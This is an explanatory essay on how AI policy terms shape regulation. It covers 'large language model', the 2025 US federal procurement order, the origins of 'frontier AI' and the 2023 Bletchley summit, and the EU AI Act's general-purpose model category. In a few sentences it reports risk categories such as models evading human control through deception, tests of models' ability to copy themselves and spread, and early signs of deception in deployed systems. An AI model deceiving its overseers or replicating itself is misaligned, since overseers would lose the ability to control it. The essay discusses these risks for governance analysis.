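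Federal policy has since moved away from parts of the list. According to a notice on the web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the general framework, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction applied to the framework, not the Profile, but the Profile's entries on information integrity, bias and the environment cover similar topics. In mid-2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offered the 2024 Profile and described the framework as under revision. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.

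### Systems that score people

The main objection to "generative AI" as a policy category is that it sorts systems by their output, and some of the systems that affect people most produce only a number or a yes or no. Examples include classifiers that score job applicants, programs that set borrowers' credit limits, and programs that compare faces on security cameras with police photographs. If legislators come to think of AI as software that writes essays and draws pictures, they may regulate chatbots and overlook programs that reject mortgage applications.

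How much is lost depends on what other laws exist. A ban on discrimination in hiring or lending can apply whatever software a company uses. Regulators can also choose a broader term. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework that covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. It uses "Super Intelligence" for all of them, so a bank's scoring model and its chatbot fall under the same framework.

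There is still a good case for some rules specifically about generated content, because generative systems can produce things that a credit-scoring system can't, such as a pornographic video with a real person's face or an invented court case that a lawyer then cites. The remedies also differ. Viewers can learn most of what they need to know about a synthetic photograph from a label, but someone whose loan application a machine has rejected needs the reason and a way to appeal.

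This reply justifies some of the duties that regulators have attached to the term, but it doesn't always justify limiting them to generative AI. China's labeling duty makes sense only where there is content to label. But its duty to prevent discrimination in training data and design would make just as much sense for a scoring model, so text generation doesn't explain why the Measures apply that duty only to generative AI.

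The objection has also become harder to answer as companies use LLMs to score people. If an employer asks an LLM to rank 200 résumés, that use isn't generative AI under Toner's definition. China's Measures would not cover it if the employer built the tool for itself. The NIST Profile does apply, because the underlying model is a generative foundation model. NIST mentions employment and lending as areas where many organizations could make the same mistakes because they rely on the same model. A definition based on the model can therefore cover some decisions that one based on the use would miss, but it still leaves out older classifiers that do the same job.

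### What counts as a large language model

"Large language model" sounds more exact, and Toner calls it the most specific of the terms she explains. Yet people disagree about how large the model must be, what counts as language, and even whether the word refers to a model or a product. In the traditional technical sense, a language model is any model that assigns probabilities to upcoming words. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, observe that people now use "LLM" quite differently in research, in the news and at US Senate hearings, usually without saying what it covers. They offer a working definition with three criteria:

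1. The model represents text and people can use it to generate text.
2. It has been through large-scale pre-training, which for English they set at one billion tokens.
3. People use it for *transfer learning*, meaning that they reuse what it has learned on other tasks, by fine-tuning or by prompting it.

Rogers and Luccioni's second criterion measures size by the amount of training text. Most people take "large" to refer to the number of parameters, as Toner does, but there is no agreed minimum, and any minimum would soon have become outdated as models grew. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, about 1,600 times as many as the larger version of BERT four years earlier. tinyBERT, a compressed model with only 4.4 million parameters, meets the training-text criterion because it was trained on the same 3.3 billion tokens as BERT. Rogers and Luccioni reason that a model shrunk to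 save computing power, while keeping similar performance, should still be called a large language model.

They admit that the billion-token threshold is arbitrary. It is also low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15,000 times as much text. Training a model of tinyBERT's size on a billion tokens once takes around 9 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The criterion can separate LLMs from small older models, but a regulator could not use it to identify powerful LLMs.

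An *n-gram model*, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, qualifies as an LLM under these criteria if someone builds it from a big enough collection such as Google Books, though few people would call it one today. The original word2vec, which turned words into lists of numbers that reflected their use, learned from more than 100 billion tokens but fails the first criterion because it doesn't generate text by itself. ELECTRA, a discriminative model that learns to spot words that another program has swapped into a sentence, fails for a similar reason. Rogers and Luccioni note that changing "generate" to "generate or score" would admit it. With that change, "LLM" would no longer be a subset of "generative AI".

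The word "language" has become a problem because few leading models handle only language. Toner asked in 2023 whether a model trained on programming code counts as an LLM, or one that mainly handles text but also accepts images. Rogers and Luccioni count GPT-4 as an LLM because it outputs text, whatever other inputs it accepts. Their test works less well for Gato, a DeepMind model that could control a robot arm and play video games. Toner considers Gato a possible foundation model but not an LLM. However, it could also chat and caption images, so it might well be an LLM by Rogers and Luccioni's criteria.

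Agents raise the same difficulty in everyday products. A model that runs commands on someone's computer is still producing text, so it remains an LLM by this definition. But the term doesn't indicate that the text can trigger actions. A rule written for LLMs with chatbots in mind might require truthful answers without covering actions such as deleting files.

The term can also refer to either a model or a system built on it. Toner notes that people sometimes call ChatGPT an LLM and sometimes say that an LLM powers it, which hardly matters in conversation but can matter in a contract.

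Rogers and Luccioni want researchers to state which definition they are using, though they don't expect everyone to adopt theirs. Stating a definition is probably enough for research, but a government buying software needs one that its suppliers can't choose for themselves.

### The 2025 US procurement order

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only LLMs built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to be factually accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

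The order's title and principles refer to "AI", but its binding part applies to LLMs. It defines an LLM as "a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to "generate natural-language responses to user prompts". The order sets no threshold for "vast", but this is unlikely to matter much in practice, because any model that answers general questions well enough for an agency to buy it has probably learned from an enormous amount of text. The requirement that the model generate responses to prompts has more effect. It excludes BERT, which Rogers and Luccioni count as an LLM, so a document-search tool built on BERT would fall outside the order.

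The definition also poorly fits the order's opening examples of biased AI, since two of the three involve images. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers. In the other, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. A chatbot that passes such requests to an image generator contains an LLM, but a stand-alone image generator isn't an LLM because it doesn't give natural-language responses.

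The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, partly fixed this in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to use its guidance on documentation "where practicable" when they buy image, voice or multimodal generators, but makes the guidance mandatory for LLMs. If the White House had written "generative AI" instead of "LLM", image generators would have had the same binding terms from the start. The choice of term therefore had a real but modest effect on the duties imposed.

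In practice the duties are mostly paperwork. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model). OMB requires agencies to ask every LLM vendor for at least an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data. An agency planning more sensitive uses can also ask for other information, such as bias test results or details of changes the developer made to comply with foreign or state rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

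OMB also had to decide how to handle purchases that don't clearly fit the definition, or that fit it but raise other concerns.

| What an agency acquires | How OMB's guidance applies |
|---|---|
| A chat assistant | Contract terms on both principles |
| Office software with an LLM inside | The agency must also ask how the LLM was developed and how it operates |
| An image or voice generator | Similar documentation where practicable |
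| An LLM under a free, open-source license | No contract terms, but the agency should check the model before use |
| An LLM in a national security system | Exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the guidance |
| A classifier that scores benefit claims | The agency decides, and OMB's advice on non-LLM models covers only generative tools |

An LLM that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work is also exempt, as is any AI that an agency examines as a regulator or investigator instead of buying for its own use.

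The last row of the table shows the old gap recurring in a new place. Suppose one agency buys an LLM-based tool to rank job applicants and another buys a conventional classifier for the same purpose. OMB applies its requirements to every LLM an agency buys, regardless of its use, so the first tool comes with contract terms and the second may have none. Even for the first tool, the principles concern truthfulness and ideology, so an applicant who suspects that the ranking was unfair would get more help from employment law than from them.

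Agencies worked for much of 2026 to write the guidance into contracts. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter that put the principles into its new solicitations and orders for LLMs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard clause. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) described the July draft as an overhaul of LLM procurement, although the headline called it an AI rule. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the GSA made some of the changes industry groups wanted and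 set October 19 as the starting date. The Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles the same month, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it. The executive order has no end date, so its definition of an LLM could outlast the guidance that made it workable.

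## "Frontier AI": from a research adjective to the subject of the 2023 UK summit

Until 2023, "frontier" was an ordinary adjective that writers occasionally put before "AI". Between July and November of that year, it became the name of a class of models, and companies and officials used it for an industry association, a British government taskforce and the subject of the first global summit on AI safety. Critics objected that the word suited the companies building those models and drew attention away from harm other AI systems were already doing.

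### A neutral adjective

Brigitte Nerlich's *Frontier AI* (October 2023), published less than two weeks before the summit, traced the phrase through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and databases of news and academic articles. The dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI" but defined the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". In the news, Nerlich found the first clear uses of the phrase around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* described China as a leader in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The academic database Scopus returned only nine articles, the earliest a 2019 piece by Chinese authors on AI in medicine.

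In these examples, "frontier" describes research and means roughly "cutting-edge". Another 2019 Chinese article, on finance, listed expert systems as frontier technology, although businesses had been using these programs of hand-written rules since the 1980s. The Chinese writers were probably translating *qianyan*, which means the leading edge of a field and has no connection with settlers or the Wild West. Some of them raised ethical problems such as privacy, but the word "frontier" did not imply danger.

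### Danger enters the definition

In May 2023 a paper on testing models for extreme risks, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, gave "frontier AI models" a technical definition. The definition, which Schuett (2023) quotes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, required a model to be close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and to differ from other models in scale, design or its mix of abilities. Both criteria compare a model with other models, and neither refers to harm.

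*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 6, 2023) added harm to the definition of frontier AI. It defined the term as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Its examples were models that let a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

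They chose "could" deliberately, because they wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, when no one yet knows what it can do. A rule limited to models with proven dangers would apply too late for that. Since no one could predict which models would turn out dangerous, they suggested that regulators begin with foundation models that advance the state of the art, perhaps identified by a very large amount of training compute. A regulator would therefore have to start by ranking models, even though the definition is about danger.

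Taken strictly, the definition covered few if any of the models then in use. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed foundation models did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous, but that it would be prudent to assume the next generation could. The definition also excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with such a program, since anyone who builds it can foresee the harm. They worried about general models because dangerous abilities can appear unintentionally, safeguards are hard to make reliable once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly.

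They also said they had avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used that term and they wanted a name for a narrower class. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation and left the exact scope to others.

### Which models qualify

Twenty days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an association called the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition did not mention danger, although the Forum's purpose was safety. The companies used the definition to decide who could join, since members had to develop and deploy such models.

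No model on the market can exceed the best model on the market, so read literally, that test would exclude the founders' own released models, which they presumably didn't intend. The Forum has since changed the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum says it deliberately made this definition broader than the state of the art so that more organizations can contribute.

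The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined frontier AI in a third way, as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Adding "match" meant that the definition included the leading models of the time.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in October 2023, was frontier AI under the British wording but not under the Forum's original wording, if "exceed" is taken literally. It was at most a borderline case under the definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, because that paper reported no sign of severe danger in deployed models.

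Later models can also fall between the definitions. Suppose the best general model on the market scores 80 on a broad set of tests, and the best one that has been widely available for a year scores 60.

| Model | Anderljung and colleagues | Forum, 2023 | Forum, now | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general model, scores 85 | If it could be dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New general model, scores 80 | If it could be dangerous | No | Yes | Yes |
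| New general model, scores 70 | If it could be dangerous | No | Yes | No |
| Old general model, scores 50, can teach a beginner to make a bioweapon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Narrow model that designs nerve agents | No | No | No | No |

The fourth row matters most for safety because every relative definition stops covering a dangerous model once better models overtake it. Maas points out this drawback in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

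Whether a model counts as frontier AI can also depend on how general it is. In *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, the law firm Allen & Overy notes that the British government meant to include advanced language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard but treated the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the term more broadly than any of the 2023 versions, adding the agents, teams of agents and robots that people build on the most capable models. It also allows the boundary to move when someone gives a system new tools or permissions. Under that definition, the same model might be less of a concern in a chat window than when it controls a company's servers.

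The British definition is probably the one researchers use most. Schuett co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* but uses the government's wording in his own article. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)*, which proposes that developers make a structured argument that a model is safe, uses it too. The definition allows both to call a model "frontier" without first showing that it is dangerous.

### The taskforce changes its name

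In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised both "vital AI safety research" and help in seizing the opportunities of foundation models.

The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on September 7, 2023. Its first progress report explained that an AI system approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and that one better at modeling biology could do the same for biological threats. The report gave "these potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the new name (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Twelve days later, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, similarly told Parliament that the name acknowledged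 the taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). He also recalled that the government had first set up the taskforce to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

The emphasis had clearly moved from adopting AI to testing it for danger, but most of that change came before the renaming, which seems to have reflected a decision Hogarth and the government had already made. Hogarth had written a newspaper article about "God-like AI" before he became chair. By the day of the renaming, the taskforce had recruited researchers from AI safety organizations and formed a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and spread. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

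The government took the definition from researchers. Nerlich noticed that the September announcement described frontier AI in the words of a July blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, by three researchers who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. The government was therefore using the version that made danger part of the definition. By late October it had switched to the version based on ranking, which a report by the government's science office (GO-Science, 2023) calls "the government's chosen definition". The change may have made the term easier to use at a summit, since a government or company could agree that GPT-4 was frontier AI without conceding that it was dangerous.

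### What the summit covered

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Its introduction defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing physical, psychological or economic harm from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. It then narrowed the agenda to the risks of *misuse*, such as someone using AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and *loss of control*, in which advanced systems might not act according to human values and intentions.

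The organizers left out misinformation, bias and mass automation because, they wrote, existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best place to address them. They said they did not want to minimize these risks. They named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Within the UK, they pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation. The summit was supposed to complement this work without repeating it.

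The other processes were a weaker substitute than this explanation suggests, although avoiding duplication is a sensible aim for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. If the harms of automation were left to those forums, most of these countries had little say in discussing them. In Britain, the white paper had proposed five principles and drawn more than 400 responses, but Camrose told Parliament that the government would wait until after the summit to publish its own response.

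The organizers seem to have started with the risks they wanted to discuss and then found a term, "frontier AI", that mostly fit. They more or less said so in the introduction, where they described choosing systems "based on the risks they may pose". They included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, even though their own definition of frontier AI excluded them. They left misinformation and unfair treatment to other processes, even though a general-purpose chatbot can cause both and they acknowledged that AI "both at the frontier and not" posed such risks. If the term had decided the agenda, the narrow systems would probably have been left out and these risks included.

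Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was open about this choice. Computer Weekly reports that he did not think people needed to lose sleep over existential risks at the time, but he thought the summit should focus on them because the consequences would be so serious.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the largest American trade union federation. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes it at length. The letter called the summit a closed-door event focused on the "remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", which came from "the very same corporations who now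 seek to shape the rules". It gave examples of harms already occurring:

- an algorithm firing someone from their job
- a lender profiling an applicant by identity or postcode
- biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing
- big technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses

Much of the software behind the first three was far from the frontier. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias. A summit on "foundation models" or "generative AI" would also have excluded most of these systems, so the letter's complaint is only partly about the word "frontier".

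The summit discussed wider harms to some extent. CSIS lists four main categories of risk on the agenda the summit followed: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI's spread through society. The chair's statement by the UK government called misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing" but also recorded substantive discussion of AI's wider impact on society. The open letter was right about the priorities, though "speculation about remote risks" doesn't describe everything the summit discussed. Its objection to who was invited is harder to answer, because discussing workers is different from inviting their unions. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions and other civil-society groups had been "denied proper representation".

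### Did OpenAI coin it?

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, thought the term "frontier AI" showed the AI industry's control over the summit. When the British government published the agenda for the opening day, he wrote on Twitter that the government had let the industry decide what to discuss, that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks were "mostly imaginary". He wanted a discussion of people's actual hopes and fears. In comments quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, he suggested that priorities could be misinformation in elections, deepfake abuse, labor rights, privacy, and the risks to artists and other creators.

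The claim that OpenAI coined "frontier AI" is wrong if it refers to the phrase itself, since Nerlich's examples go back to 2018 and none of the early ones comes from OpenAI. The claim is doubtful even for the technical meaning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, replied to Stilgoe that the first proper definition he could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Only four of that paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the first author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Shevlane's earlier definition came from a paper led by Google DeepMind. Ó hÉigeartaigh also believed that people had been using the term before anyone defined it, and a search of published articles can't show whether OpenAI researchers were among them.

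Stilgoe's broader point still holds. OpenAI posted *Frontier AI Regulation* on its own website when the paper came out. Three of the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum had employees among the authors, and two of the six main authors worked at OpenAI. The paper says that no author's employer necessarily endorsed it. Within three months, the British government was using a definition from the same circle of people. The companies helped to define the phrase and then made it popular, though they did not invent it.

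It is less clear whether this served the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed registration, outside scrutiny and possibly licenses for their most valuable products. These requirements would cost the companies money, though they might also keep out smaller competitors that couldn't afford to comply.

Some of the people using the term had thought carefully about how it would sound. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* is a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about catastrophic risks discuss their work. It advises people to pick a term that describes the right systems and won't have "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience. It notes that one person associated "frontier" with colonialism, but that "frontier AI" was generally well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. As evidence it cites John F.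 Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a proposed science law called the Endless Frontier Act. It also warns that the term might make its users seem more sympathetic to industry. The alternatives "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" sounded to many people like science fiction.

The guide shows that advocates considered how policymakers would receive a word as well as what it meant, but not that they planned the success of "frontier AI". It mentions the Frontier Model Forum, so it was written after the companies had adopted the term, and its default term was "advanced AI", chosen because it was plain and neutral. Choosing words for an audience isn't improper, and Stanford also considered outsiders when it chose "foundation model".

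### The American frontier

Other critics objected to the word's connotations. In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) argues that terminology can itself do harm, and the article's title calls on readers to "reject so-called 'frontier AI'". The article has become the standard citation for objections to the term, but researchers still use it. Schuett and *Safety cases for frontier AI* both note Helfrich's criticism in one sentence and keep the term.

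In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to the word "frontier" because of its history in America. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that westward expansion had made Americans self-reliant and democratic. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick described how white settlers had used the idea of a frontier to justify subjugating other people. Schneier and Sanders call this idea a "permission structure", a story that lets people feel entitled to take what they want. They fear that it will give AI companies the same excuse.

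They draw several parallels between the American frontier and AI. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land but were allowed to stake private claims to what they found there, and AI companies train models on copyrighted work before courts have decided whether they may. Expansion benefited settlers and harmed Native Americans. They compare this to the treatment of Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing data for OpenAI, including descriptions of extreme violence and abuse. They also worry that belief in American exceptionalism will encourage an arms race with China and persuade Americans that rules for other countries needn't apply to them. Their remedies include decent conditions for data workers, publicly owned AI models, caps on corporate profits and international cooperation.

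Most of these complaints, though serious, would still apply if everyone said "advanced AI" instead. Companies were training models on text from the web and relying on low-paid data workers well before July 2023, so they can't have needed the word to justify starting. Schneier and Sanders also write that people were calling the models behind chatbots "frontier AI" as early as 2018, but Nerlich's examples from that year don't support this because they concern research in general. The leading Chinese uses of the phrase don't derive from the American West.

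The guide from the Effective Altruism Forum gives Schneier and Sanders some indirect support. It notes that "frontier" may have pleasant associations with discovery and innovation, and its author assumes that this is partly why the Frontier Model Forum uses the word. Nerlich links these associations to the American mythology that Schneier and Sanders criticize. An official who hears the word this way might be slower to regulate, but *Frontier AI Regulation* used the same word to argue for more regulation. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest either pioneering innovation or a threat to human existence. None of these critics tested which meaning most people take from the term.

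### One category among several

Defenders of the term usually argue that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models. A model that becomes able to help with a biological weapon is likely to be one of the best of its time, so a government with a few dozen specialists should test the best models before the thousands of others. A fixed list of models would be out of date within months, while a category that moves with the technology keeps those specialists working on the newest ones. Later evidence gave this argument some support. As of mid-2023, Anderljung and colleagues had seen no severe danger in deployed models, but in October 2024 *Safety cases for frontier AI* cited evidence that existing systems could help with cyberattacks and showed early signs of deception.

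The argument works better for deciding what to test first than for deciding who should have lasting duties. An ability that appears at the frontier later reaches cheaper and freely available models, which many more people can use. The Effective Altruism Forum guide also warns that models behind the frontier could cause a catastrophe. As a partial answer, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that once regulators know what kind of training produces a dangerous ability, they could cover any model trained that way, even if it is no longer among the best. That would mean dropping the relative definition once there is a better alternative.

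Defenders also reply that "frontier AI" was never meant to be the only category. Anderljung and colleagues call regulating frontier AI "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and want governments to deal urgently with risks from current systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in a 2026 article for strictly separating frontier laws, which should cover exceptional risks that come from a model's capabilities, from laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, which depend on how people use a system. It cites Colorado's law on automated decisions and Illinois's changes to its Human Rights Act as examples of these other laws.

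The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that criticized the summit's focus, accepted part of this case, granting that "frontier AI" could be convenient shorthand for newer and more powerful systems. But it objected to using extreme risk to decide what international governance should cover, because in 2023 that would have left out every existing system. The division of labor is reasonable when both sets of laws exist, as they do in some American states in 2026. In 2023, the British government had a summit and a taskforce for frontier AI but only an unfinished consultation for other AI, though this doesn't establish whether the frontier work slowed the rest.

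Even the attention to frontier AI produced few binding rules at first. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power and the Public Interest*, contrast the grand language of the 2023 initiatives with their results, which were mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary.

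## The European Union's choice of "general-purpose AI model"

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, had no category for the models behind chatbots. Later drafts introduced "general purpose AI system", then "foundation model", and finally "general-purpose AI model". The duties of the companies that make such models also changed from draft to draft, but usually not because of the change in name.

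### From intended use to general purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by *intended purpose*, the use planned by the provider (roughly, the company that puts a system on the market). Systems meant for hiring, credit scoring and other listed purposes were "high-risk", and their providers would have to check training data, keep documentation and arrange human oversight. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) notes that the proposal contained little or nothing on foundation models and generative AI. Because GPT-3 had no particular purpose, OpenAI would have had almost no duties for it. A small firm that turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool would have had all the high-risk duties, including checking training data it had never seen.

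National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, introduced the phrase "general purpose AI system", at first as part of an exemption. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed that selling such a system should not by itself bring it under the Act. France chaired next and reversed this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, the position the Council adopted on December 6, 2022 added a title on AI systems with many possible purposes. If such a system could serve a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements, unless it had ruled out all those uses in good faith. The phrase was also very broad, with image recognition and translation among its examples.

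Model developers lobbied against this. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. The company argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but said that others could put it to high-risk uses. *Time* reported that Google and Microsoft had also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk purpose.

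### The Parliament's foundation models

ChatGPT came out six days before the Council adopted its position, and the European Parliament wrote its own version with chatbots in mind. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports that the Parliament adopted this version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Parliament borrowed Stanford's term "foundation model" and much of its definition. It added that the model had to be designed for general output, according to the paraphrase in PYMNTS's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023).

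Developers of foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever their customers used the models for. Developers of models that could generate complex text, images, audio or video would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023) explains.

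OpenAI told *Time* that it supported the separate category, which makes sense because the Parliament's list of duties was shorter than the full set for high-risk systems. *Time* concluded that OpenAI's lobbying seemed to have worked. The lobbying probably helped, but members of the Parliament had their own reason for a separate category, since duties written for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were a poor fit for a general-purpose model.

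More than 150 executives from European companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter that June complaining that the Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use. One of the organizers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had a stake in Mistral, a new French developer of language models.

### The November 2023 paper and the final deal

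In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, which was the principle behind the 2021 draft. Press reports also suggested that France and Germany wanted to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Both explanations could be true. The paper's argument was close to the one OpenAI had made a year earlier.

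Within days, the Commission offered a compromise that replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept some binding duties and reserved the heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". Developers of those models could use codes of practice to show that they complied. The negotiators reached a deal on this basis in December, and the Act became law in 2024.

Suppose company A trains a large chatbot model and company B builds a hiring tool on it. B has high-risk duties under every version because hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, but A's duties differ between versions.

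| Version | Name for A's model | What A owes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | Almost nothing, unless A offers the model for a listed use |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Adapted high-risk duties, unless A rules out high-risk uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Risk reduction and documentation, plus the duties for generative AI |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation model | A code of conduct, at first without penalties |
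| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Documentation and copyright duties, plus risk duties if the model has systemic risk |

The change from "foundation" to "general-purpose" seems to have mattered little, because the Commission could have written the same two tiers for foundation models. The change from "system" to "model" mattered more, because a developer that sells only access to a model could argue that it doesn't sell a system. The final wording removes that argument.

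### The definition and the 10^23 test

Under the final Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Providers must document the model for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Parliament first proposed the summary as a duty for generative AI, but the Act requires it for every general-purpose model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation but not from the copyright policy or the summary, and they lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk.

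The definition doesn't specify how much generality is "significant". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that no one could list all the relevant tasks, and instead use an indicative test of 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus language, image or video output. The compute figure is based on a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.

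The consultation draft had put the figure at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The European Commission explains that the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. So it chose the number partly based on which developers would be covered.

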